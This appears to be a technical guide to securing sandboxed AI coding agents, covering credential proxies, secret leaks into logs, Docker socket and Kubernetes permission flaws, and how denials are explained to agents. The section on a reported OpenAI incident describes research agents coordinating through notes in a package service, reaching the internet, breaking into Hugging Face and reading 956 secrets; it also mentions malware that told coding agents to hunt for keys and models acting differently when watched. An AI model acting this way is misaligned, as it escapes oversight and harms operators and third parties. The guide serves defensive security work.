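Narrow permissions help in both cases. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* describes two flaws in Amazon's software for running agents' code. A specially written package name could run commands inside the sandbox, and researchers at BeyondTrust used this to read the temporary credentials of the sandbox's cloud role. The commands did not escape the microVM, so the possible damage depended on what the role could do. BeyondTrust recommends giving the sandbox no role if its code doesn't need cloud access.

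A short lifetime does little to protect a credential that attackers use as soon as it leaks. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) reports on an experiment by Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis, who published 300 container images containing decoy keys. In the first round of 100 images, the median time from publication to use of an AWS key was 51 seconds. An attacker would have had nearly the full hour to use a one-hour token. By contrast, bots tested the OpenAI keys early, left them mostly alone for weeks, and then emptied an account about a month after the last upload. The researchers suspect that thieves were reselling the keys. Short lifetimes would make stolen keys harder to resell, and they also reduce the risk from credentials left in old logs and backups.

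The same experiment supports giving keys narrow permissions. Some OpenAI and Anthropic keys in the second round had restricted permissions, and nobody used those keys to make a call that consumed tokens.

Approving requests individually is the only one of the three measures that can stop a misuse the credential permits. NanoClaw can hold a request open while an administrator reviews its destination and a preview of its content. If no approver is reachable, it refuses the request. Since people approve most prompts they see, approval works best for rare actions with serious consequences, such as publishing a release. The invented company already reviews every pull request, so an extra prompt before each push would add little.

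### Secrets that come with the source code

Injection protects only the secrets that stay on the host. Developers often keep others in a project directory, typically in a `.env` file of passwords and keys for local testing. A read-only mount stops the agent from changing this file but not from reading it.

Docker's clone mode can expose credentials to an agent even though it stops the agent from altering the original project. The agent works on a private copy, but to make that copy, Docker mounts the whole original directory read-only in the sandbox. The mount includes files that Git ignores, such as `.env`, which developers exclude so that nobody publishes it by accident. Anthropic lists other files to keep out of the sandbox, including cloud credentials, package registry tokens and private keys.

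An agent may open a `.env` file for an innocent reason, such as learning the name of a key. In Docker's example, the agent needs the name to connect a program to an outside service. The key's value is then in the model's context too, and can end up in a test file or a commit. Docker's article also cites GitGuardian, a company that sells secret detection, which found that AI-assisted code on public GitHub leaks secrets at roughly twice the usual rate.

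Attackers also look for these files. In August 2025, somebody published malicious versions of Nx, a build package with about four million downloads a week. Their installation script looked for coding agents on the developer's machine and told them to search the home directory for keys and `.env` files. GitGuardian counted 2,349 distinct stolen secrets in 1,079 repositories, and more than 1,100 of them still worked when it checked.

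The build server should therefore fetch a fresh copy of the library from the code host for each task instead of copying a developer's directory. A fresh copy contains only committed files, but someone may have committed a secret by mistake, so the company should also scan the copy and its history before the agent starts. If a test needs a password, the company can create one for a throwaway test database.

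### An approval that ignored the destination

A proxy can hide a key and still send it to the wrong server. Docker released a fix for a flaw of this kind, CVE-2026-136998, on 30 November 2026. Peyton Kennedy, who discovered the flaw, published Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* the same day.

Docker Sandboxes can run *kits*, packaged agent configurations that anyone can write. A kit names the services it uses and the destinations that should receive their credentials. Since version 0.43.0, users have had to approve a third-party kit's use of a credential, and Docker saved each approval with its list of destinations.

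The proxy then ignored that list and checked only that the user had approved the service, such as "anthropic" (Faisal, 2026, *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Let Malicious AI Agent Kits Steal Developers' API Keys*). The approval wasn't tied to a particular kit or version, so an attacker could publish a harmless kit, wait for users to approve it, and then release an update with a different destination. The next time the agent ran, the proxy would send the user's real key to the attacker's server without requiring new approval.

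The flaw affected all 13 built-in services, including OpenAI, GitHub and Google. Docker shares stored secrets among all sandboxes by default, so the attacker would have received the key that every sandbox on the machine used. Endor Labs rated the severity 8.2 out of 10. Kennedy demonstrated the attack with a test key, and according to PCQuest the published findings don't confirm widespread exploitation. Exploitation may be hard to detect, however. According to SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026), the logs didn't record that the proxy had added a key, so a theft looked like any other permitted request.

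The proxy is another example of Hardy's confused deputy, because it held the user's key but let the kit's author choose the destination. Docker's earlier documentation noted that a kit's own injection rules limited which requests could carry a credential, but an attacker who controls the kit also controls those rules.

Version 0.55.0 checks the destination against the user's approval. The proxy sends an API key only to destinations approved for API keys, and keeps a separate list of destinations for sign-in tokens. An approval that names no destination doesn't count. Users of versions from 0.43.0 up to the fix should upgrade, review their approvals and replace any key that may have leaked. Endor Labs also advises a review when a kit's reference points to something whose contents can change, such as a branch or folder.

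On the build server, the administrator should store each credential with its permitted destination in a file that neither the agent nor any downloaded package can change. The proxy should check the destination of every request against this file. It should log the name of the credential it added and the destination, but not the credential's value.

### How secrets reach the logs

*Telemetry* is monitoring data, such as logs, metrics and traces. A trace records the steps that one request went through. Secrets get into telemetry because programs record whatever might help explain a failure, often including settings and requests that contain credentials.

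Many programs print all their environment variables when they crash or run in debugging mode. OSV's *MAL-2026-13280*, a record of a malicious package, notes that such a dump routinely contains cloud credentials and access tokens. According to IndiaNIC, Docker fixed a flaw, CVE-2025-6587, that put sensitive environment variables into diagnostic logs.

Build logs are a particular danger for open-source projects, which often publish them. In March 2025 an attacker altered tj-actions/changed-files, a component that more than 23,000 GitHub repositories used in their automated builds, so that it printed the builds' secrets into their logs. A later count found exposed secrets in 218 repositories. Most of the secrets were GitHub tokens that expired when the build ended, which limited the damage.

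Request headers and settings can leak through traces. LinuxSecurity's *SUSE Advisory 2025:02289-2 on Docker Credential Leakage & DOM Risks* (2025) lists a fix for CVE-2025-0495, a flaw that sent credentials from users' Docker build cache settings to telemetry endpoints. The injecting proxy needs particular care because the headers it handles contain the real tokens. If somebody turns on full request logging there to debug a fault, the log will contain every secret that was supposed to be kept from the sandbox.

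Command lines are a less obvious place for secrets to leak. Docker warns that a secret typed as part of a command ends up in the shell's history and is visible in the list of running processes. Typing the name of an environment variable instead keeps the value out of the history but not the process list, because the shell inserts the value before it starts the program. Endpoint detection programs commonly record command lines, and a log shipper may then copy them to the central store. Docker's command can avoid this by reading the secret from a prompt or from another program's output.

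The transcript of an agent's conversation with the model can also leak credentials into logs. If the agent opens a `.env` file early in a task, the runtime resends its contents with the rest of the message list at every later step. A password from that file can then appear in dozens of log entries if the company logs each request to the model.

### Where to redact, and who may read the store

A company can remove secrets before a record leaves the machine or after it arrives in the central store.

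Redacting secrets before data leaves the machine keeps them out of queues, backups and other companies' monitoring services. The machine may also have the secret's exact value, which makes it possible to search for it. Docker's proxy does this with replies, because a service may repeat a request's headers in an error message. After adding a custom secret to a request, the proxy masks the original value and three common encodings of it in the reply. It doesn't catch a secret that the service has split across several fields, and it doesn't inspect WebSocket messages, which some services use for live connections.

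Redaction at the store is easier to manage because one set of rules covers every machine, and staff can run a new rule over old records. But the rules normally identify secrets by pattern, such as the prefix of a GitHub token, so they miss passwords without a recognisable format. By the time a rule runs, the secret has also crossed the network and perhaps reached a backup.

The build server should redact secrets at the source and use the store's search to detect any that get through. The redaction has to run outside the container, because a compromised agent could switch it off inside. When the search finds a secret, the company should replace the credential as well as delete the record, because someone may already have copied it.

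Neither method is reliable enough to let everyone read the store. The staff who run the build server and investigate incidents need full access, while developers usually need only the redacted output of their own jobs. The agent needs no access, since its logs can travel one way. The log shipper needs permission to add records but not to search them. Exports need similar limits. NanoClaw lets only owners and administrators upload a trace of an agent's session, so that a stranger in a public chat can't obtain one.

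### Planting a dummy secret

The company can test all of this with worthless secrets. As a quick test, Docker suggests starting a throwaway sandbox, printing the variable that would normally hold the key, and checking that only the placeholder appears. This shows only that the key isn't in that variable. A fuller test uses two dummy secrets, each a long random string that starts with a recognisable marker. One tests whether the proxy keeps secrets out of the container, and the other tests the redaction.

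1. The administrator puts the *vault dummy* into the secret store, next to the real credentials, and links it to a small test service inside the company. The service records each header it receives and repeats it in an error message. For the test, the administrator adds it to the egress allowlist.
2. The administrator writes the *workspace dummy* into a `.env` file in the agent's copy of the library and adds its value to the list that the source redaction searches for.
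3. The agent runs an ordinary task. It also calls the test service, reads the `.env` file and runs a test that fails and prints its environment.
4. The administrator checks that the test service received the vault dummy. If it didn't, the proxy never injected anything, and finding no trace of the dummy elsewhere would prove nothing.
5. The administrator searches the logs for both dummies, and then searches the container for the vault dummy.

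The log search comes first because a search command contains the dummy credential, and a program that records commands could log it and cause a false alarm. This search should cover the proxy's log, the container's output, the log shipper's temporary files, the saved transcripts, the central store and any public build page, and should include common encodings of each string. In the container, the script searches the files, each process's environment and the command lines.

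| Where a dummy turns up | Likely cause |
| --- | --- |
| Vault dummy in the container's files or environment | Somebody passed the secret in directly, or a mount includes the secret store's files |
| Vault dummy in the transcript | The test service's error message came back without masking |
| Vault dummy in the proxy's log | The proxy records complete headers |
| Workspace dummy in the central store | The source redaction missed a format or a log file |
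| Workspace dummy in a pull request | The agent copied a secret from a file into its work |

The agent is supposed to find the dummy secret in its workspace, and the dummy will also reach the model provider unless the company redacts prompts. Real secrets should stay out of the working copy because they would be exposed in the same way.

The company should repeat the test after every change to the proxy, the agent runtime or the logging. No legitimate task uses the dummy credential in the vault, so the company can leave it there between tests and raise an alarm whenever the proxy injects it or its value appears in a log.

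## Host services: telling read access from control

Some host services hold information that would help an agent, such as the container daemon's list of running test databases or the firewall settings that show which downloads will fail. An administrator who wants to share this information usually looks for a read-only option. But "read-only" can describe the file through which the agent reaches a service, the type of request the agent may send, or the effect its requests can have. Only a limit on the effect prevents the agent from controlling the service.

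A *control interface* is any connection through which a request from the sandbox can make the host act or change its settings. Many control interfaces look harmless because people mostly use them to read information.

### The container daemon's socket

Docker's daemon receives instructions through a *Unix socket*, a connection point with a file path that lets programs on the same machine exchange messages in both directions. When a developer types a Docker command, the command-line program sends a request to this socket, and the daemon carries it out, normally as root.

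Docker advises letting only trusted users control its daemon, because anyone who can send it requests can ask for a container that includes the host's entire file system, and then read or change every file. This is a documented feature, so it works even on a fully updated machine. An agent that can reach the daemon's socket effectively has root access to the host, even if the agent itself runs as an unprivileged user in a hardened sandbox.

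ai-jail, an open-source sandbox for coding agents, had this weakness until July 2026. It combined bubblewrap, Landlock and seccomp, and it hid the user's home directory. But whenever it found Docker's socket on the host, it mounted the socket in the sandbox, because coding agents often need to start a test database. A user then reported that an agent could read any file on the host this way. In *AI-Jail* (2026), the tool's developer explains that none of the sandbox's layers could prevent this, because the daemon does the work outside the sandbox. Version 1.16.0 leaves the socket out by default. If a user asks for it, the program warns at launch that this amounts to giving the agent root on the host.

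Mounting the socket read-only doesn't make it safe, though some administrators assume it does. A *bind mount* makes a host file or directory visible at a path inside the sandbox. A read-only bind mount stops the agent from changing the contents of an ordinary file, but a socket has no stored contents, and its path only identifies the program to connect to. The read-only option does stop the agent from deleting the socket or changing its permissions. The agent can still connect and send messages, because sending a message doesn't write to the file system, and the daemon carries out the same requests as it would with a writable mount.

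A socket can also get into a sandbox by accident. Kubernetes recommends forbidding mounts that include the container runtime's socket, and points out that mounting a parent directory exposes it too. On the build server, the start-up script's search for sockets would find a socket exposed this way.

The permissions on the socket file control who can connect. Docker moved its interface from a local network port to a Unix socket in version 0.5.2 partly to use these permissions. But they don't distinguish between requests, so a program that is allowed to connect can send any request.

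### What a filtering proxy can do

A filtering proxy can restrict individual requests. It connects to the real socket, gives the client a different one, and forwards only the requests that an administrator has allowed. A monitoring tool could then list the running containers but not create new ones.

Filtering Docker requests by type alone doesn't protect secrets. Docker's interface uses web requests, in which GET normally fetches information and POST changes something. A proxy that allows every GET request lets a client copy files out of a running container, including any private keys stored there. The client can also read a container's environment variables, which often contain passwords, by requesting the container's details. The administrator therefore has to approve specific requests and know what each one returns.

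Letting an agent create containers safely is harder. Starting a test database takes the same type of request that can mount the host's disk, so the proxy would have to read the details of each request and refuse any that include host directories, privileged mode, host namespaces or devices. Docker similarly warns that web servers that create containers for their users must check every parameter, so that a malicious user can't create an arbitrary container.

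The user who reported the ai-jail flaw proposed a proxy that accepts a mount only if the agent can already write to that directory. This seems a good rule for files, since the agent gains no new access to them, but the proxy would need more rules for Docker's other options. It should also refuse any option it doesn't recognise, because a later version of Docker may add one that nobody has reviewed.

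Most of these proxies can't identify which program sent a request. They apply one set of rules to everything that arrives on a connection, so two programs that need different rules require two proxies. A proxy is a reasonable choice for a monitoring tool that sends a few fixed requests. A separate daemon is safer for an agent that builds and starts containers, because the agent's isolation would otherwise depend too heavily on the proxy's rules.

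### A separate engine, and the tools outside it

Docker Sandboxes run a separate Docker Engine, with its own daemon, inside each agent's microVM, and the agent has no connection to the real host's daemon. The agent can build images, start databases and even mount the whole file system of the engine's host, which is the microVM. The agent already has administrator rights there, so controlling the engine gives it little extra power.

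A *rootless* engine runs under an ordinary user account, so an agent that controls it gets that user's access instead of root's. This might be acceptable on a server where the account owns nothing else, but it offers less protection on a developer's laptop, where the account usually owns the SSH keys and every project. A job that only builds images can instead use a tool such as Buildah, which doesn't need a daemon.

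Docker's separate engine doesn't cover tool servers that run on the host. Users connect an agent to these servers through a gateway that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to language models. If a server starts a container, it uses the host's Docker. The agent's request then leaves the microVM and reaches a program with the user's privileges. A tool that only lists containers may be harmless, but one that accepts arbitrary container options is as powerful as the host's Docker socket. The administrator has to check each tool server and any other connection to the host, such as a forwarded SSH agent.

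On the build server, the library's tests don't need any other containers, so the agent should get neither the daemon's socket nor a proxy for it. If the tests later need a database, the start-up script can start a throwaway one before the agent runs and mount a socket that leads only to that database. The agent can then use the database but can't influence how the daemon creates it.

### The Kubernetes permission that looked read-only

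Kubernetes calls each machine it manages a *node*. On every node, a program called the *kubelet* starts containers and answers requests about them through a network interface. Clients can use this interface to read metrics and logs or to run commands inside the containers.

A Kubernetes permission combines a resource with a verb. Reading normally requires the verb "get", while running a command in a container should require "create". Many administrators therefore treat a role that contains only "get" as read-only.

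One resource, `nodes/proxy`, covered much of the kubelet's interface, from health status to running commands. The Kubernetes design document *KEP-2862* (2024) describes how monitoring tools came to need it. They used to read health status and lists of containers from a port that required no login. Kubernetes disabled this port by default because it was insecure, so the tools switched to the port that requires authentication. The kubelet had separate permissions for metrics, statistics and logs there, but a tool that read health status or lists of containers needed `nodes/proxy`. Disabling the insecure port therefore encouraged administrators to grant this much more powerful permission, which they often limited to "get".

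In January 2026, Helton's *nodes proxy rce* (2026) showed that "get" was enough to run commands in any container on the nodes a tool could reach. The cause is a mismatch between how a connection starts and what it does afterwards:

1. To run a command interactively, a program needs a connection that carries data in both directions. WebSocket is a common protocol for this.
2. The WebSocket standard requires every connection to begin with a GET request, whatever its purpose.
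3. The kubelet translates this GET into the verb "get" and checks whether the program has that permission.
4. The connection opens and the kubelet runs the command without checking for "create".

When Helton requested the same operation with an ordinary POST request, the kubelet refused because the account lacked "create" access. An administrator who tested that way would have concluded that the permission was safe.

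The audit log is little help in detecting misuse. Kubernetes normally records commands at its API server, which receives requests for the whole system. A direct connection to the kubelet bypasses that server, so the log records the kubelet's permission check but not the command it ran. Helton found 69 Helm charts (packages that install software on Kubernetes) that mention the permission. They include charts for Datadog, Elastic and several Grafana tools, although some charts use it only for optional features.

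The Kubernetes security team replied that the behaviour was intended. A second check would require changes in both the kubelet and the API server, and the team considered it brittle and potentially incomplete. The team preferred to give monitoring tools narrower permissions so that they no longer needed `nodes/proxy`. Helton pointed out that Kubernetes 1.35 had already fixed the same mismatch in a related permission by always checking for "create". Narrower permissions are still worth having, but Helton's objection is strong because a second check would also protect systems whose administrators never revise their roles.

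Kubernetes 1.36, released in April 2026, finalized the narrower permissions, which grant access to health status, configuration and lists of containers separately, as was already possible for metrics and logs. Running commands still requires `nodes/proxy`. When a tool requests health status, the kubelet first checks for the specific permission, then accepts `nodes/proxy` if the tool has that instead.

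This fallback keeps older tools working after an upgrade, but it also lets them keep the access they had before. A system that runs version 1.36 with unchanged roles is just as exposed as it was under 1.35, according to *Kubernetes 1.36 quietly buried one of the worst RBAC patterns in production*. Administrators have to find every role that contains `nodes/proxy`, including those limited to "get", and replace the permission with the specific ones the tool uses. They can also use a policy to reject new grants of `nodes/proxy`, and restrict which machines can connect to the kubelet.

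A credential's stated purpose can be as misleading as its verb. Kubernetes keeps its settings and secrets in a database called etcd, and operators issue certificates to programs that check whether etcd is healthy. The Kubernetes project warns that these certificates can typically read and change everything in the database, because etcd usually accepts any request from a client with a trusted certificate.

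The invented company doesn't use Kubernetes, but its log shipper could create a similar problem if somebody gave it the container daemon's socket to add container names to log entries. The log shipper processes text that the agent writes, so a flaw in that processing could give the agent control of the daemon. A review of the sandbox should therefore include the permissions of any monitoring tool that handles the agent's output, even if the agent never connects to that tool.

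### OpenAI's package service

An agent can also misuse a service it needs for its work. In 2026, OpenAI trained and tested research models as agents in containers that mostly had no direct internet access. OpenAI let them install software through Artifactory, a package service it hosted internally. Most of the agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another, but many of their containers shared an Artifactory credential.

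OpenAI's technical report, published in August 2026, describes what happened:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 May | One agent left a note in the package service asking for a missing file. Others later found such notes and added their own. | |
| 26 May | Agents used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. | Around this time, an internal team saw message board activity and some of the forbidden internet access. |
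| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator rights over the service. | A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about scanning of the internal network. On-call staff advised that the test run did not need to stop. |
| 4–7 July | Heavy use by the agents made the service unavailable. | An alert on 5 July led responders to the compromise. They rebuilt the service, made fixes on 5 and 6 July, and resumed the tests on 7 July. |
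| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. | OpenAI did not detect the break-in at the time. |
| 19 July | Agents took control of a host machine and read 956 stored secrets. | A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. Responders began to stop the tests at 17:37. |

OpenAI had given the agents a credential to download packages, but the credential also let them write files. Since many agents used the same service, any of them could leave a message for the others, so they could create the message board without exploiting a flaw. The repairs in July removed the shared credential and blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator rights, but within two days the agents had found another way to leave messages.

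The agents' route to the internet depended on flaws in the package service. The containers' network restrictions blocked direct connections to outside addresses, but the service could make those connections, and the agents got it to do so for them. OpenAI calls this a *transitive* path, and an allowlist can't block it.

The package service also gave the agents a possible way to control other machines. They replaced a trusted container image in its cache with their own, and any job that fetched the image would have run their code. OpenAI found no evidence that any job did.

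The advice on 27 June not to stop the run is hard to defend in hindsight. The responders had already discovered that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The alert may have seemed less serious because it came from a cybersecurity test, in which agents are supposed to attack things. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists the alert among several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and reports that the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the message board when they handled the July outage.

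On 19 July, the agents read the 956 secrets during the delay between the alert and the first attempt to stop the tests. The secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own security monitoring tool.

OpenAI then removed the package service from this research environment, required a microVM for every job there, and at first blocked all outgoing connections. Its longer-term plan includes these changes:

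- Two independent sets of network restrictions apply to high-risk jobs, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure.
- OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces every service that these jobs can still reach, so that none of them offers a way around the restrictions.
- Technical controls prevent a job or a compromised service from changing its own network limits.
- If staff receive a serious alert from the system that monitors the models' reasoning and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

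The 30-minute rule requires staff to have a reason to let a suspicious run continue, whereas on 27 June they looked for a reason to stop it.

A bug-fixing agent is much less likely to behave this way on its own. The models in this incident were running without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, which gave the agents a motive to look for answers elsewhere. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that attacks on infrastructure became over 100 times less common when it ran the models with the instructions and software from its products. But an attacker could use prompt injection to give a bug-fixing agent a motive, and the agent would then have the same opportunities through the package service.

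The build server's package mirror is a service of this kind. The company should give the agent download-only access, without a credential that other jobs share. The mirror should have no internet connection. Many mirrors fetch missing packages from the internet on request, so an agent could trigger outside connections and send out data in the names of the packages it requests. The company can avoid this by having a separate program copy approved packages to the mirror in advance. The mirror can then be a plain file server, which has far less code to attack than a full package service. The agent's mirror should be separate from the one other teams use, so that a compromise can't spread to their builds.

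### A test for hidden control

Before connecting the agent to any service, an administrator can work through four questions:

1. What is the most powerful request that the service would accept over this connection? The service's documentation is a better guide than the requests the agent's tools normally send.
2. Whose authority does the service use to carry out the request?
3. Can a request make the service contact another system, or store something that another program or agent will later read or run?
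4. Can the administrator remove these powers from the service itself? If not, the agent should not have the connection.

The administrator should then try a few forbidden requests from a fresh sandbox and check that the service refuses them. A refusal doesn't prove that the operation is blocked, because the same operation may succeed in another form, as Helton's POST request showed. It is safer to connect the agent to a service that doesn't have the dangerous function.

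For the build server, the test gives these results:

| Service | Why the agent might want it | What a powerful request could do | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Container daemon | To see which containers are running | Create a container with access to all the host's files | No connection |
| Endpoint detection program | To learn why a program stopped | Exclude a directory from scanning or turn off protection, if the product accepts such commands | No connection |
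| Firewall | To learn why a download failed | Open a route to the internet | No connection |
| Secret store | To get a token | Return secrets that belong to other jobs | No connection; the proxy and the code host tool fetch what they need |
| Log shipper | To deliver its logs | Change which files it collects or where it sends them, if it accepts remote settings | No connection; the log shipper collects the container's output from outside |
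| Package mirror | To download libraries | Replace a package that other jobs install, or contact an outside server | Downloads only, from a separate mirror with no internet access |
| Model API | To send prompts | Use file storage or other functions of the same account | Model requests only, through the proxy |
| Code host tool | To read issues, fetch code, push a branch and open a pull request | Start an automated build that runs the agent's code elsewhere | The four actions, with automated builds held until a person has reviewed the branch |

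The code host tool is the easiest of these to misjudge, because the company has already limited it to four harmless-looking actions. Many code hosts start an automated build when someone pushes a branch, and they often take the build's instructions from a file in that branch. Docker lists such files among those users should review after an agent has worked on a project. If the build server ran these builds outside the sandbox, the agent could push its own instructions and have them carried out there. The company therefore has to hold the builds until someone has reviewed the branch, including its build files, or run them in a sandbox as strict as the agent's.

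## What to tell the agent about the host's security tools

The build server's agent has no connection to the firewall or the endpoint detection program, but they still affect its work. A download fails, or a scanner rejects a program that the agent has just compiled. The company has to decide how much to tell the agent about why this happens. Telling it the rules lets it work within them, but an attacker who takes control of the agent also gets whatever the company has told it.

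A good test for each fact is whether it helps the agent stay within its limits or helps it escape notice when it goes beyond them. For the build server, the test gives these answers:

| When the agent learns it | Fact | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always | Its own limits, such as writable directories, permitted destinations, the four actions on the code host, and memory | The agent can plan around a limit, and knowing the limit doesn't remove it |
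| Always | That the company monitors its work | The agent can expect checks, and the notice reveals nothing about how they work |
| When it happens | That the host denied an action | Otherwise the agent may mistake the denial for a fault and retry |
| When it happens | A reason code | The agent can distinguish a fixed rule from a temporary problem |
| When it happens | What to do next | The agent can take a permitted route, ask or stop |
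| When it happens | The scan result of a file it produced | The agent can remove or rebuild the file before a person reviews the work |
| Never | Detection rules and thresholds | An attacker could stay just below them |
| Never | Paths that the scanner skips | An attacker could put harmful files there |
| Never | Versions of security products | An attacker could look up their known flaws |
| Never | Open alerts | An attacker would learn which actions staff had noticed |
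| Never | Other workloads' data | The task doesn't need it, and it may contain secrets |
| Never | Administrators' identities | An attacker could use the names in a deceptive message; a role such as "operator" is enough |
| Never | Whether a monitor is down | An attacker would know when nobody was recording |

Some models behave differently when they believe someone is watching, so the notice about monitoring should be the same in every run and give no hint of which runs staff examine closely.

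### What an unexplained error costs

In many sandboxes, an agent whose action is blocked sees only the error that the operating system or a network program returns. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how 12 coding agents cope with this on 89 command-line tasks, first without restrictions and then under a strict policy that limited network access to 205 domains, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. Nobody told the agents about the policy. A blocked website returned a bare "403", the standard web code for a refusal, and a write to a protected directory failed as it would on any read-only disk.

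The researchers confirmed that 82 of the 89 tasks still had a permitted solution, but the success rate on those tasks fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. The agents rarely gave up early. Most of the additional failures were runs that ran out of time, and most of the rest ended with a wrong solution. Runs that hit a network restriction averaged 10.5 network denials. When the researchers studied one agent more closely on two tasks, its median cost roughly tripled, and workarounds accounted for 97% of the increase. For example, the agent rebuilt a set of programming tools from source code because it couldn't get them the usual way.

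Some workarounds were legitimate. An agent that couldn't reach the main archive for the R programming language could install the same packages from an approved site, and a message naming that site would have saved it the search. For the seven tasks without a permitted solution, a message could have told the agent to stop. But the experiment didn't test such messages, so it can't show how much of the loss came from the missing explanations and how much from the restrictions. Some of the repeated denials may also have come from package installers, which often retry automatically.

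Unexplained errors also affect the people who run agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) includes a user report that the Windows sandbox of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, returned an access-denied error for every command, which forced users to turn the sandbox off or give the agent full access. A clearer message wouldn't have fixed that fault, but users who can't tell whether an error comes from a fault or a rule may turn off a sandbox that is working correctly.

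### Whether an explanation helps

Two experiments compared explained denials with unexplained ones. In *MetaPermit*, Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026) describe a system that uses fixed rules to allow or deny each tool call. They reran 70 cases in which an agent under attack had been denied a tool call, using three kinds of response. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested five models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on customer service tasks, with 1,390 runs for each kind of response. Their explained denials contained the violated rule and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange.

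| Experiment | Response to a denied call | Tasks completed | Recovery after a denial | Repeated denials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ma and colleagues | Specific reason | 60% | 50% | In 56% of cases with a denial |
| Ma and colleagues | Generic denial | 53% | 33% | In 70% |
| Ma and colleagues | No notice | 50% | 35% | In 77% |
| Sankar and colleagues | Violated rule and hint | 70.9% | 9.1% | 719 blocked calls in total |
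| Sankar and colleagues | Notice that the call did not run | 68.9% | 5.5% | 983 blocked calls in total |

The recovery figures from the two experiments aren't comparable. Ma and colleagues counted cases in which the agent still finished the user's task, while Sankar and colleagues counted denied actions that the agent carried out after meeting the missing requirement.

In both experiments, agents ran into fewer repeated denials when they received an explanation. The effect on completed tasks is less certain. In the first experiment, the gap between giving a specific reason and giving no notice was seven tasks out of 70, which could be chance. The two-point gap in the second experiment could also be chance. That experiment included runs without enforcement, in which the models completed 72.7% of tasks. Bare denials reduced this by 3.8 points, which was statistically significant, while denials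 with explanations reduced it by 1.8 points, which was not.

The explanations didn't weaken enforcement. Sankar and colleagues report that no forbidden call ran with either kind of message. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, only two out of 70 attacks succeeded, both when the agent received no notice. The agent sees a message only after a fixed rule has decided whether the call runs, so the message can't change that decision.

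A denial message should focus on what the agent should do next, because pointing out the faulty part of a call helps little when the whole call was wrong. Sankar and colleagues found that a wrong value in the call, such as the wrong payment method, caused only 252 of 1,613 denials. In the other cases, the agent needed a different tool, an earlier step or the customer's approval, or should have dropped the action.

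Small models may fail to use even a good explanation. In *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026), one model sent the same faulty call four times even though a refusal named the missing fields. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) offers a reason. Once a failed call and its error message were in the transcript, small models reproduced the call exactly in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before. Most of the effect came from the presence of the failed call, which the models tended to copy, and very little from the wording of the error. The host itself therefore has to limit repeated calls.

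Longer messages can also do harm. *AgentFaultBench* (2026) compared neutral feedback with a detailed message that listed the unfinished steps and told the agent to report the task as incomplete if a required step remained blocked. In one group of cases where the detailed message led to a worse result, the agents stopped with six tools still available. The instruction to report the task as incomplete may have caused this, or another part of the message may have. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) found that removing a warning helped one model and hurt another. A company should therefore test its messages with the model it uses, and limit any instruction to stop to the denied action so the agent can continue with the rest of the task.

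Suppose the build server's agent tries to download a library directly from the internet. A good denial message would tell the agent that the destination isn't permitted, that retrying won't help, and that it should use the company's mirror. If the mirror doesn't have the library, the agent should mention this in its pull request and continue with any work that doesn't depend on it. The message doesn't need to name the firewall product or the person who wrote the rule.

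### How Codex and NanoClaw explain a refusal

Codex can have a second AI agent review requests to cross its sandbox boundary. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, when the reviewer denies a request, the main agent receives the reasons and an instruction not to pursue the same result through a workaround. The main agent may continue only with a substantially safer alternative; otherwise it must stop and ask the user. The user can approve one retry of the exact action, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

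Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial, and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. To limit repeated requests, it also ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. This limit works even if the model ignores the explanation.

A compromised agent can ignore the instruction not to seek a workaround, so the sandbox still has to block other routes. But the instruction makes the agent's later behaviour easier to judge. An honest agent that receives only a "403" may mistake the refusal for a fault and try several other routes, which looks much like an attack. If an agent tries another route to the same destination after a clear refusal, staff have a better reason to investigate. The signal is still noisy, since more than half of the cases in Ma and colleagues' experiment where the refusal gave a specific reason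 included a repeated denial.

The reviewer's written reasons can explain an unusual case better than a fixed code, but it is harder to control what they reveal. Codex's default review policy is public, so the reasons probably give an attacker little new information. The build server's denials come from a few fixed rules, so a short list of codes with prewritten advice is enough. Prewritten text also can't accidentally include a secret or a detail about another job.

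When a person makes the decision, a free-text reason is more useful. NanoClaw lets an administrator reject an agent's request with a one-line note and passes the note to the agent. The message attributes the decision to "admin" without giving a name. If the administrator doesn't write the note within about five minutes, the agent receives a plain rejection, so it doesn't wait indefinitely.

### Rules that the agent can read but not change

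The agent's permanent limits can go in a file that it reads at the start of a task. NanoClaw, for example, mounts the agent's configuration and standing instructions read-only on top of the writable workspace, so the agent can look up its settings but can't give itself more access. NVIDIA's OpenShell, a sandbox for agents, also lets agents view their policy and recent denials.

NanoClaw doesn't show the agent every rule. Administrators may add only certain host directories to a sandbox, and NanoClaw keeps the list of them outside the project directory, where no container can reach it. The agent doesn't need this list, because it can tell what it can read from the directories already in its sandbox.

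Write protection has to cover the records of decisions as well as the rules. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) tested a confinement system for coding agents with its sandbox removed. The agent's process could then approve its own commit by editing the store of approvals, and could delete entries from the audit log. Christodorescu and colleagues list similar failures in real products. For example, they attribute a flaw in the coding agent Amp that allowed arbitrary commands partly to poor tamper protection for the trusted part of the system.

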